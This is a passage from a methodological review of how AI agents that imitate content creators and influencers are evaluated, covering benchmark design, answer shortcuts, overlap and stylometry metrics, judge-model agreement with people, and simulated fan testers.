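All four models did worst on the microblog questions, where the distractors are definitely real replies. This suggests that real replies make harder distractors, but the three parts also differ in language and kind of text, and the novels were probably in the models' training data.

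Du and colleagues' selection method may have kept the microblog questions from being even harder. They started with 8,045 candidate questions, removed users with very short or repetitive replies, and ranked the remaining questions by a similarity score. They kept the 2,000 in which the true reply stood out most from the closest distractor.

Three people also answered 50 of the microblog questions. They averaged 64 percent, and their majority vote was right 66 percent of the time. GPT-5 scored 60 percent on the same 50 questions, compared with 46.9 percent on all 2,000, so the sample may have been easier than average. Its score was only three questions below the majority vote, though Du and colleagues conclude that models remain considerably below the human baseline. The three people were strangers to the users and had only the same written history as the model, so someone who had followed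 a user for years might do much better.

TwinVoice divides likeness more finely than MindEcho does, into six capabilities. The examples come from the microblog questions.

| Capability | What the real reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion consistency | Repeats a view from the person's history | Says again that they watched a show for one actor, and praises the acting |
| Memory recall | Refers to something that only the history explains | Uses a nickname that the post doesn't mention |
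| Logical reasoning | Gives reasons, as the person often does | Argues from a narrow river and a nearby road that ice drifting probably didn't cause an accident |
| Lexical fidelity | Uses a personal catchphrase | Opens with "OMG", as in an earlier reply |
| Persona tone | Uses the person's usual sarcasm, irony or exaggeration | Says that a performer's legs nearly caused a nosebleed |
| Syntactic style | Repeats a distinctive sentence shape | Starts with "Wow wow wow" and piles up short exclamations |

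Opinion consistency, memory recall and logical reasoning correspond roughly to domain knowledge, and the other three to tone. Averaged over choosing and writing tasks, the models were best at repeating catchphrases and known opinions, and worst at tone and at recalling the person's history. An agent may therefore reproduce a creator's catchphrases but get their jokes wrong, and a single tone score would hide this difference.

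The labels are rough, however. GPT-5 had to assign a main capability to every reply, even one that anybody could have written. Its instructions suggested memory recall or syntactic style for very generic replies, which may partly explain the low scores for memory. The instructions also excluded common slang from lexical fidelity, yet the printed example of it is "OMG", though this is a translation from Chinese.

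### Choosing a reply and writing one

An agent talking with a creator's followers has to write its replies without four options to choose from. In another of TwinVoice's tasks, the model writes its own reply, and a judge model decides which of the four options it most resembles. The model succeeds if the judge picks the person's real reply.

GPT-5's average fell from 71.2 percent when choosing a reply to 48.5 percent when writing one, or from about 62 to 31 percent after correction for guessing. The drop somewhat exaggerates the difference. A person could answer a post in many ways, so a faithful reply might resemble a distractor, and the judge makes mistakes.

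Du and colleagues report that writing an answer was consistently harder than choosing one, but their results include two exceptions. GPT-4o-mini scored 39.2 percent at choosing and 41.3 percent at writing on Telegram, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 43.9 and 48.0 percent on the novels. The two tasks can also rank models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by five points at choosing but scored slightly lower at writing (47.9 percent). In InterviewSim, the separately fine-tuned adapters had the best multiple-choice scores for their base model but contradicted the record more often in free replies. A builder who compared models only by multiple choice could easily pick one that does worse when it has to write its own replies.

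MindEcho's 73.91 percent therefore probably overestimates how often the agent would state the creator's opinion without seeing it among the options.

### Test questions from the training material

Because MindEcho's test questions and training dialogues come from the same transcripts, a knowledge question will often concern an opinion that the model was trained on. For example, a training dialogue might cover whether breakfast matters, and a test question might be whether to eat when you aren't hungry. A correct answer shows that the model learned its training data, but not how it would handle a new subject in later videos.

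Nobody has measured how much this raises MindEcho's scores, and research on public exam questions gives only a loose guide. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked 12 multiple-choice tests for questions that appear online, where models may have read them during training. On MMLU, a large set of college-level questions, ten models averaged 85 percent on the questions that appear online and 75 percent on the others. In eight of the 12 tests, though, the models did better on the questions that don't appear online. Fine-tuning on 300 videos by one person exposes a model to the material much more directly than a web page does, so the effect in MindEcho could be larger and more consistent.

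A model can also answer some tone questions without recognising the person's manner of speaking. Xu and colleagues note that the correct answers often quote the video directly. When retrieval puts the same words in the prompt, the model can choose the option that repeats them. This may help explain why GPT-3.5 did much better on tone than on knowledge when given the correct source video.

A simple program could test for this by counting the words that each option shares with the retrieved passage and choosing the option with the most. If the program scored 80 percent, an agent's score of 89 percent would be weak evidence that it can match tone. Xu and colleagues report no such comparison.

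### People the model already knows

In InterviewSim, GPT-4.1 scored 85.9 percent when given only the person's name, and the best method scored 89.3 percent. Models start near chance on the little-known creators in MindEcho, which leaves far more room for improvement.

Fame doesn't explain the high name-only score very well, although GPT-4.1 had presumably read a great deal about these people. Li and colleagues sorted all 1,000 people into ten groups by the number of earlier interview answers available. On three-option questions, the name alone gave 87.0 percent in the group with the fewest answers (74 on average) and 85.6 percent in the group with the most (1,375 on average). Interviews are an imperfect measure of fame, but if memorized facts produced most of the score, it should rise with media coverage. In the main comparison, about 91 percent of the test questions came from interviews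 later than GPT-4.1's training data, though people do repeat old stories in new interviews.

The questions may be easy. Li and colleagues found that name-only accuracy was 85.4 percent with three options and 85.5 percent with a misconception added as a fourth. If the model had known some answers and guessed the rest at random, the fourth option should have lowered its score to about 83.6 percent. But the model chose the misconception in only 2.8 percent of questions, presumably because it was easy to dismiss.

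The length of the options is another clue. Given only the name, the model was right 88.2 percent of the time when the correct option was the longest and 80.2 percent when it wasn't. Its overall accuracy was 85.4 percent, so the correct option must have been the longest in well over half the questions, compared with a third expected by chance. A program that always picked the longest option would therefore score well above chance.

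Li and colleagues don't report a test that omits the person's name, which would show how much of the 85.9 percent depends on knowing who the person is.

### Answering without the question

Models can often find the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three sets of exam questions. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent.

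In one example, the hidden question was what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

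The invented breakfast question has the same flaw. Three options answer yes and only A answers no, so a model could choose A as the odd one out without knowing anything about the creator. Questions about counter-intuitive opinions are prone to this flaw because GPT-4, when asked for three reasonable alternatives to an unusual view, may well write three versions of the usual one.

Choosing the right option without seeing the question sometimes requires real ability. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces for ARC and found that models often tried to work out the missing question. When they did, their guess at the question was correct 83 percent of the time if they chose the right option, but only 9 percent if they chose a wrong one. *BenchMarker* therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option and fail to infer the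 question. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of suspect questions from 83 percent to 6 percent.

That distinction matters less for role-playing agents. A model can tell that a question is about breakfast and still know nothing about this creator's view of breakfast. If the model is given no name, profile or transcript, anything it scores above chance comes from the wording of the options or from general knowledge, so it is not evidence of fidelity to the creator.

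MindEcho's knowledge questions seem to contain few useful shortcuts. Models given only a profile scored little better than chance on them, although attractive mainstream distractors may have cancelled out the benefit of any shortcuts. The same models scored higher on the tone questions, so shortcuts could have helped them much more there. Newer models may also find clues that the 2024 models missed.

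*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends removing the answer options. A model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. This method changed several models' rankings.

### Building a sounder test

A test that keeps the multiple-choice format should take its questions from videos published after all the training material. The agent would take the test twice, first without access to the new videos and then with them added to its retrieval store. The first score would show how well the agent extends the creator's views to new material, and the second would show whether it can keep up as the creator publishes new videos.

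The distractors should come from real people where possible. For a knowledge question about breakfast, a builder could collect answers from other health creators, then rewrite all four options in the same plain style and length. For a tone question, the distractors should come from people who share the creator's opinion, so that only the tone differs. Such people will be hard to find for the most unusual opinions.

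Someone also has to check that only one option is right, since two creators may agree. Model-written distractors can also be correct. MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU, used them to make the questions harder. *BenchMarker* estimates that the share of questions with a correct distractor rose from 10 percent in MMLU to 22 percent in MMLU-Pro, and the share with implausible distractors rose from 7 to 17 percent. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct option was "zero" and a distractor was "does not change".

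For InterviewSim, a researcher answered 300 sampled questions while able to see the source interview, and agreed with the answer key on 294. This is good evidence that the interviews support the marked answers, but it can't rule out that a statement in another interview makes a distractor true as well.

Finally, the builder should give the same questions to a model with only the options, with the question but no name, and with the name alone. The best of these scores, b, can replace chance in the correction formula:

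(p − b) / (1 − b)

The best method in InterviewSim achieves 24 percent of the possible improvement when b is the name-only score. The MindEcho agent achieves 62 percent on knowledge and 78 percent on tone when b is the same Qwen2 model's profile-only score on each, though overlap between the training and test material probably inflates both figures. The formula can't yet be applied to TwinVoice because Du and colleagues report no scores for models that haven't read the person's history.

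## Scoring free replies against the person's real words

Researchers can score an agent's free reply by measuring how close it comes to the target person's real reply to the same comment or question, if one exists. However, the person could have answered in many other equally typical ways, and only one answer is on record.

### Counting shared words

Xu and colleagues took 50 real exchanges per creator from comment sections and compared several agents' replies with the creators' own, using four standard measures. ROUGE-2 depends on how many pairs of neighbouring words the replies share. BERTScore uses embeddings to match each token in one reply with the closest token in the other, so "cream" gets some credit for matching "moisturiser". MoverScore also compares embeddings, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would rate the similarity.

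| Agent | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BLEURT | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEcho | 39.1 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2 14B, fine-tuned | 37.9 | 58.0 | 53.4 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4, profile and retrieval | 30.8 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4, profile only | 18.0 | 50.2 | 41.1 | 43.9 |

MindEcho scored highest on every measure. GPT-4 with retrieval was 7 points behind the fine-tuned Qwen2 model on ROUGE-2 but slightly ahead of it on BERTScore, perhaps because GPT-4 conveyed similar content in different words.

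A ROUGE-2 score of 39 is surprisingly high for free replies to comments. TwinVoice used BLEU-1, which matches single words rather than the word pairs used in ROUGE-2. Single words match more easily, yet the best model averaged only 19. The two measures are calculated differently, but the gap suggests that the content creators in MindEcho give very predictable replies or repeat in the comments what they say in their videos.

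Shared words are a poor guide to whether a reply is right. Suppose the health creator's real answer was "You don't need breakfast in the morning," which has six pairs of neighbouring words. An agent's reply of "You do need breakfast in the morning" matches four of them, or 67 percent, but means the opposite. "Skip it and wait until lunch" matches none, even though it agrees with the creator. Comparing embeddings helps more with the second reply than the first, because a sentence and its negation tend to have similar embeddings.

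The problem is worse when replies are very short. Peng and colleagues give an example in which a follower wrote "Thanks, boss." The influencer answered, "Because we're friends!" and the agent answered, "No problem." People who knew the influencer rated the agent's reply 3.83 out of 5, but its word-overlap scores were zero. Across the study's human-rated replies, the rank correlation with people's ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was −0.01 for BLEU, −0.04 for ROUGE-L (related to ROUGE-2), 0.02 for BLEURT and 0.28 for BERTScore.

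Embedding scores also depend heavily on the data. In TwinVoice, all seven models had BERTScores between 61.9 and 64.2 on the Chinese microblog and between 84.0 and 84.4 on the English novels. GPT-3.5's average was less than one point below Claude Sonnet 4's, although Claude was far better at picking out a person's real reply. A builder can use such scores to compare two versions of an agent on the same comments, but can't judge an agent from a score of 60 alone.

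### Habits of wording

Stylometry measures writing habits, such as how often someone uses particular words, punctuation marks or sentence shapes. Authorship verification uses these habits to decide whether two texts have the same author. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but he put them in grammatically different places, and forensic linguists could tell his emails from hers. An agent that says "darling" in every reply could make the same kind of mistake, copying a person's word but not the way they use it.

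Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and told it to rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. They then applied six verification methods. Each method's result was converted to a log-likelihood ratio:

log [P(evidence | same author) / P(evidence | different authors)]

A positive value supports the texts having the same author. The imitations generally did not pass as the target's work. Some methods rejected them more reliably than real texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than a person's. A verifier can therefore reject an imitation for resembling a model's writing, even if the imitation captures some of the person's style.

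Newer models don't do much better from a prompt. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by each person and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. They measured style with LUAR, a model trained to give texts by the same author similar embeddings, and calculated the distance between two texts as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In the wider collection of reviewers, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. The threshold that best separated these two kinds of pairs was 0.265, so an imitation passed if its distance from the person's reviews was below that.

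Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5 percent. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. The real reviewers would always have passed, because Gupta and Ishihara selected only people whose reviews were all within 0.265 of each other.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples. When Gupta and Ishihara compared one half of each person's own reviews with the other half, they found only 58 exact matches across all 100 people. A prompt that forbade copying reduced Gemini's total only to 690. Gemini also copied some sentences with small changes. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

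An agent with retrieval has the person's sentences in its prompt, so it could pass a style test by pasting them together. The builder should also measure how much of each reply is copied from the prompt. Copying isn't always a fault, since creators repeat their favourite lines too.

These experiments used only prompts, and a fine-tuned agent might pass far more often. In the work on literary authors, fine-tuning removed nearly all the signs that a commercial detector used to identify AI writing. Gupta and Ishihara also cite an attack that fooled verifiers in up to 78 percent of impersonation attempts. A builder who trains an agent to pass one verifier should use a different verifier for the final test.

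Creators' comments are hard for an agent to imitate and for a verifier to judge. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) applied several authorship tests to imitations of ordinary people, and the models did worse on informal writing, such as blogs and forums, than on news and emails. The finance influencers' replies are also much shorter than the Amazon reviews, which were about 700 words long, or the 500 tokens of disputed text that Zeng and Nini used from each Twitter user. A builder would have to pool dozens of replies, which gives a verdict on the agent as a whole but can't identify the replies that went wrong. The verdict also covers only tone, so a skincare reply with the wrong dose could easily pass.

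### When the judge has never heard of the person

A judge model can assess meaning and behaviour as well as wording. When it scores an agent that plays Hermione Granger, it can use what it learned about her in training, but it probably learned little or nothing about a finance influencer on a Taiwanese forum. Without further information, it can assess only whether a reply is plausible for an influencer in general, so a polite, ordinary reply may score well even if the real person is known for being rude.

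Judge models can also struggle to identify who is speaking in a conversation. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with human-written dialogue from novels, scripts and video transcripts. People got 90.8 percent right and the models did worse. Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge must be able to identify speakers before its judgements of role-playing mean much. The argument is weaker when the judge can compare a reply with the person's real one, but it applies fully when the judge must recognise a voice from a short profile.

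Peng and colleagues tried to solve the problem by giving the judge, GPT-4.1, material about the influencer. They took real exchanges from the test period and turned them into the same three kinds of notes that SIBPersona uses to write replies: facts, speaking habits and reactions. There were too many notes for one prompt, so they selected a few by clustering. The method, K-medoids, groups notes with similar embeddings and keeps the most central note of each group. From M notes it keeps

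k = √(M/2), rounded up

For one influencer, this selection reduced 2,424 facts to 35, 446 speaking habits to 15 and 274 reactions to 12. It covers the influencer's usual range, but it may miss a rare and very characteristic reaction because few notes resemble it.

The judge receives these notes with the influencer's profile, the post, the follower's comment, the real reply and the agent's reply. It scores facts, style and reaction in separate runs, and each run has its own list of possible flaws. For facts, these are contradictions of the person's history and errors of knowledge. For style, they include unusual words, the wrong sentence length, missing catchphrases and a general loss of character. For reactions, they include misreading the comment and choosing a response that the influencer wouldn't choose. The judge gives each flaw a severity from 1 to 5, and the score is

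max(0, 100 − 5 × total severity)

One flaw of the highest severity costs 25 points, and four of them reduce the score to zero.

The judge gave "No problem", the agent's answer to "Thanks, boss", an average of 81.67. If this is the mean of the three scores, they add up to 245 out of 300, so the severities add up to 55 / 5 = 11. Peng and colleagues don't print the individual flaws, but the judge could have reached this total as follows:

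| Run | Possible flaws | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 100 |
| Style | Lacks the influencer's warmth (4), too formal (3) | 100 − 5 × 7 = 65 |
| Reaction | Acknowledges the thanks but doesn't treat the follower as a friend (4) | 100 − 5 × 4 = 80 |

A reply of "No problem" would easily earn a perfect score for facts because it states none. The judge is also instructed to accept new content that seems reasonable. As a result, every method scores high on facts. Averaged over four models playing one influencer, an agent with only a profile scored 96.0 and SIBPersona scored 95.6. Subtracting points for flaws suits short social replies, but it would be a weak test of a skincare creator's domain knowledge because an agent could avoid penalties by saying very little.

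### Whether the judge agrees with people

Peng and colleagues compared the judge with people who had worked with one of the influencers for years. Those people rated three methods' replies to 30 comments (90 replies in total). Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.561 with the judge's scores, so the judge's scores account for about 31 percent of the variation in those ratings (0.561² ≈ 0.31). The correlation was 0.576 for style, 0.354 for facts and 0.289 for reactions, so the judge is least reliable on reactions, the quality that SIBPersona was designed to improve.

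The human ratings have problems too. Peng et al. recruited nine colleagues as raters and first asked them to rank three replies to each of ten comments by their likeness to the influencer's real reply. One of the three was the real reply, though the raters weren't told. The study excluded anyone who ranked it last more than 30 percent of the time, which left only three raters. If ties are ignored, someone who ranked the replies at random would fail this check about 44 percent of the time. Perhaps some of the six who failed were careless, but short replies may also contain too little for even a colleague to recognise the influencer.

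The three remaining raters did better than chance would suggest, since they agreed with one another to some extent. Their weighted kappa values ranged from 0.36 to 0.51. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Even these raters ranked SIBPersona's replies as highly as the influencer's own. The tie is a good result for SIBPersona, but it also suggests that the raters could not reliably tell a good imitation from the original.

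The judge and the raters disagree about whether SIBPersona beats plain retrieval. The raters gave the two systems almost identical overall averages (3.68 and 3.67 out of 5). They rated plain retrieval slightly higher on style (3.72 against 3.64) and scored both systems 3.62 on reactions. For the same influencer and underlying model, the judge scored SIBPersona higher on both style (60.1 against 55.1) and reactions (70.7 against 66.3).

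Five points out of 100 correspond to only about 0.2 points on the raters' scale, so the raters may have missed the difference. Peng and colleagues favour this explanation. They also observe that plain retrieval often copies an old reply that doesn't quite fit the new comment. Alternatively, the judge may be biased towards SIBPersona because both use notes in the same format. For example, a reply written from a note about "sarcastic comebacks" is likely to match another note about sarcastic comebacks.

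SIBPersona still came first when Peng and colleagues removed test comments that also appeared in the judge's notes, and when they took the notes from the earlier period. But all these notes were in SIBPersona's format, so the checks don't rule out a bias towards SIBPersona. The best argument for the format is that it made the judge agree more closely with human ratings. With raw exchanges as references, the correlation was only 0.355. However, that comparison depends on the same 90 replies. Peng and colleagues also don't report which method wins when the judge uses raw exchanges, which would show whether SIBPersona's lead depends on the format.

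### Contradictions and personality in interviews

Interview answers are long enough to contain facts, so InterviewSim can test for errors that short comments rarely reveal. The judge labels each of the agent's replies as contradicting the summary of facts from the person's newest interviews, supported by it, or neither. The contradiction ratio is the share of replies labeled as contradicting the summary.

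The measured contradiction rate depends heavily on the judge. For agents that had only a name to work from, GPT-4o found contradictions in 7.1 percent of replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19.9 percent, so the two disagreed about at least one reply in eight. A builder can use one judge's scores to compare agents, but not to tell a creator how often the agent contradicts them.

Li and colleagues had two people check 300 of the labels, with a third person settling disagreements. The judge was right about whether a reply contradicted the summary 88.3 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.734. These figures imply that roughly a third of the sampled replies were contradictions, a much higher share than in the full results. When contradictions are rarer, a larger share of those a judge reports are probably false alarms. A researcher also checked 300 statements in the summaries and found that 10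 contradicted the interviews.

The ratio catches wrong biographical details better than wrong opinions. Questions about social identity, such as someone's background or roles, produced contradictions in roughly 16 to 23 percent of replies, depending on the method. The rate was below 3.5 percent for questions about motivations and values. Agents may be better at values, but those answers are also vaguer, and the judge is instructed to be lenient because opinions change. A creator's agent needs a stricter rule, under which the judge would count a breakfast recommendation from the health creator's agent as a contradiction unless the creator has publicly changed their mind.

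To check the judge's 1-to-5 ratings of content similarity, people read 300 pairs of replies and picked the reply in each pair that was closer to the real answer, or declared a tie.

| Difference between the judge's two ratings | People agreed with the judge |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45.6% |
| 2 points | 74.5% |
| 3 points | 93.6% |
| 4 points | 100% |

When the ratings differed by one point, people chose the reply the judge had rated higher less than half the time. The judge can tell a good reply from a bad one, but a one-point difference means very little. The average scores of the methods in the main comparison differ by less than half a point. These differences can still be real, because random errors largely cancel out over more than 30,000 questions, but they could also come from a consistent bias in the judge, for example toward longer replies. It helps that all three judges gave higher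 scores for content similarity when the prompt contained similar interview answers than when it contained only the person's name.

The personality score has weaker support. It compares the judge's ratings of the Big Five personality traits in the agent's replies with those in the person's real answers. The judge rates each trait three times and keeps the most common rating. Suppose the judge rates the real answers high in extraversion and low in neuroticism, rates the agent's replies neutral in both, and gives matching ratings for the other three traits. The total difference is then two steps, and the similarity is 1 − 2/10, or 80 percent.

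No person checked these ratings. Li and colleagues showed only that a person's older and newer interviews produce similar profiles, which would also happen if the judge made the same mistake both times. Some of the judge's criteria are closely tied to length. Its prompt lists using more sentences than necessary as a sign of extraversion, so an agent could seem outgoing just because it is wordy. The judges also disagreed about whether including 1,000 real answers in the agent's prompt made it more or less like the person.

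### Closer to this person than to others

TwinVoice uses GPT-5 as its judge. In the ranking task, GPT-5 matches the agent's reply to one of four options. In the scoring task, it rates how closely the agent's reply resembles the real one, from 1 to 5. Du and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three human annotators on 50 items per task. For ranking, GPT-5 agreed with the annotators (κ = 0.646) almost as much as they agreed with one another (κ = 0.673). For scoring, the rank correlation was 0.591 between GPT-5 and the annotators and 0.605 among the annotators.

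These figures are better than SIBPersona's, but the task is different. The annotators didn't know the people being imitated, so the results show that GPT-5 can compare two texts about as well as a stranger can. A long-time follower might notice other things. GPT-5 also judged its own replies. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 in the writing tasks was only 0.6 percentage points in ranking and 0.01 points in scoring, so a slight bias towards its own style could explain it.

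GPT-5's replies scored higher for likeness on the microblog (2.73 out of 5) than on Telegram (1.63). Yet the judge matched the microblog replies to the right person less often, 38.7 percent of the time compared with 54.0 percent on Telegram. The two sets have different distractors, which may explain part of this. But many people react to a post in much the same way, so a reply can resemble other people's replies as closely as the target person's. For example, when the target person answered "Thanks, boss" with "Because we're friends!", the reply "No problem" was a fair match, but it would also be a fair match for almost anyone's answer.

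A simple control would expose this in any of these scores. The builder could score the replies of one finance influencer's agent against a second influencer's notes and real replies to similar comments. If the score hardly drops, it mainly measures how well the agent plays an influencer in general, rather than how closely it matches the person it was built from.

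## Simulated fans as testers

A creator's agent exists to talk with followers, and a reply that is true to the creator can still confuse or bore them. MindEcho therefore also tests its agents with simulated fans.

Xu and colleagues distinguish new fans, who don't know the creator yet, from loyal fans, who have watched for a long time. To prepare the simulated loyal fan, GPT-4 uses the comments under the creator's videos to write a profile of the commenters, covering their age range, interests, lifestyle, careers, spending habits and way of writing. The simulated fan and the agent then talk for five rounds about a particular video. GPT-4 rates the conversation on three qualities for each kind of fan, scoring each quality as 1 (poor), 2 (average) or 3 (excellent).

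| Fan | Quality | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| New | Content comprehension | Accurate content that a newcomer can easily follow |
| New | Interaction attractiveness | Reasonable, friendly replies that make the fan feel valued |
| New | Engagement appeal | Enjoyable content that keeps the fan interested and turns them into a long-term follower |
| Loyal | Fan resonance | Replies that meet the fan's emotional needs and strengthen their loyalty |
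| Loyal | Content relevance | Content that fits the fan's interests and expectations |
| Loyal | Character authenticity | Behaviour, language and attitude consistent with the creator's usual performance |

The three marks add up to a total between 3 and 9 for each kind of fan.

### What moves the scores

The MindEcho agent had the highest total with both kinds of fan. The table lists some of these totals alongside the same agents' accuracy on the multiple-choice knowledge questions.

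| Agent | Knowledge (%) | New fans | Loyal fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, profile only | 29.83 | 5.73 | 6.50 |
| GPT-4o, profile and retrieval | 70.80 | 5.99 | 7.14 |
| Qwen2 72B, profile and retrieval | 60.45 | 5.16 | 6.27 |
| Qwen2 14B, profile only | 30.57 | 4.47 | 5.16 |
| Qwen2 14B, profile and retrieval | 55.25 | 4.72 | 5.78 |
| Qwen2 14B, fine-tuned | 59.89 | 5.94 | 7.12 |
| MindEcho 14B | 73.91 | 6.02 | 7.29 |

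Retrieval more than doubled GPT-4o's knowledge accuracy, but its new-fan total rose by only 0.26, about 4 percent of the available range. Content comprehension, the only new-fan quality whose definition mentions accuracy, rose from 1.70 to 1.76. The loyal-fan total rose more, by 0.64, mostly from gains in content relevance and authenticity. GPT-4o with only a profile still scored higher on both totals than the larger Qwen2 model with retrieval, although it was far less accurate about the creators' opinions.

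In the smaller Qwen2 model, retrieval and fine-tuning improved knowledge by similar amounts, but retrieval added 0.25 to the new-fan total and fine-tuning added 1.47. Fine-tuning changes how a model talks in every reply, so the total probably depends mainly on manner. GPT-4 both wrote the fine-tuning dialogues and gave the marks, so the total may also favor the particular version of a friendly expert that GPT-4 writes.

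The judge can't check accuracy anyway, because its prompt contains the creator's profile and the conversation, plus the fan's profile for loyal fans, but no transcript. If the skincare agent warmly recommended the vitamin routine that the creator doubts, the judge could detect the mistake only if the profile mentioned those doubts. All 16 versions that Xu and colleagues tested scored between 1.50 and 1.80 on content comprehension, which is below "average". They don't explain why GPT-4 scored even GPT-4o's explanations so low.

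The printed instructions for character authenticity contain a mistake. Grades 1 and 2 describe how well the agent reproduces the creator's personality, but grade 3 repeats the content relevance text word for word and leaves out personality. A judge that followed the instructions literally would give top marks for authenticity to an agent that talks about what the fan likes, whatever its voice. The mistake may be only in the paper, not in the prompt GPT-4 received. The results don't settle this. Across the 16 versions, authenticity scores correlate at 0.90 with content relevance, as they might if the prompt contained the mistake, but also at 0.89 with accuracy on the tone questions.

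An agent scores higher on the other qualities by being engaging, whether or not the creator is. For the top grade in engagement appeal, it needs "effective strategies that convert new users into long-term, devoted fans". A sensible creator might tell a follower with a spreading rash to stop watching videos and see a doctor, but an agent that did the same could lose marks. A builder could correct for this by having the judge score the real creator's conversations with fans and using those scores as the target. If the creator scored 6, an agent that scored 8 would be too engaging. Xu and colleagues report no such baseline.

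### The check against human annotators

To test whether people would give similar marks, Xu and colleagues sampled 100 conversations involving five creators and recruited six annotators. Three graduate students who had never watched the creators marked the conversations with new fans, and the other three annotators marked those with loyal fans. According to the main text, this second group had watched some of the creators' videos, while the appendix describes them as coming from the creators' fan base.

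GPT-4's marks correlated with the annotators' marks at about 0.84 for new fans and just under 0.80 for loyal fans. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the annotators' lack of expertise in the creators' fields. Such a lack is more plausible in people who had watched a few videos than in devoted followers.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.56 between judge and raters in the study of finance influencers, and they are evidence that GPT-4 applies the rubric much as people do. But the annotators followed the same instructions as GPT-4, including any mistakes in them, so the correlations do not show that the rubric measures likeness. The annotators also read only finished conversations, so their agreement with GPT-4 does not show that real fans would have said what the simulated fans said.

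### Simulated users and real ones

The prompt for loyal fans allows little realistic behaviour. The fan has to complete five rounds, stay friendly, and respond to each answer with another question in order to "maintain high interactivity", so a bored fan can't leave. The judge for new fans has to decide whether the agent kept the fan's interest, but if those fans follow similar rules, completing five rounds is no evidence of interest.

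*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Zhou, Sun and colleagues published a large one in 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, in which 451 people played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, with a language model as the customer-service agent. Then 31 simulated users did the same tasks with the same agent.

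For each habit, such as being polite or expressing emotion, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If people showed frustration in 20 percent of conversations and a simulator did so in 5 percent, the similarity would be 100 × 10/25, or 40. Averaging such figures gives four behaviour scores. Two more scores compare how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it afterwards. The overall index is the mean of all six. The human column below compares separate groups of people with one another. The best simulator differs from row to row.

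| | People | Best of the 16 simulators in the main comparison | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 60.8 | 31.5 |
| Information given per message | 97.9 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 93.5 | 88.1 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 78.3 | 73.7 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

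Simulators differed most from people in communication style. They were too cooperative and too much alike, and they gave all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of complaining. They also rated the agent too generously, and GPT-5.1 overestimated how human it seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale. GPT-4o came closest to people on the agent's success rate but scored poorly on style. A fan test has no task to complete and depends entirely on conversation and ratings, so a close match on success rate is of little use there.

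More capable models were not reliably better at playing users, except within the GPT series, and four models trained specifically to simulate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 overall. The human customers were also acting from instructions, though, and changing a flight is unlike chatting with someone you admire. Real loyal fans may well be friendlier than airline passengers, but some of the finance influencers' followers sneered, and MindEcho's instructions rule out fans who do that.

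A better profile can make a simulated user more useful. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for maths tutoring or document writing, then rated them. GPT-4o then played the users. With simple prompting, its messages were too long and too polite, and the ratings from its conversations had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding detailed user profiles raised these to 0.77 and 0.70.

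The profiles contained more than 25 attributes, including message length, grammar and how a user gives feedback. For tutoring, interaction habits helped most. MindEcho's fan profile includes language style but mostly describes who the fans are and what they buy. A builder would probably gain more by recording how long followers' messages are and how they react to an answer they dislike.

The improvement may be smaller in practice. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation it then had to imitate, so the profile already described how that user behaved and, in tutoring, what they understood. Someone testing a new agent has no such conversation to extract a profile from.

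### Staying in character

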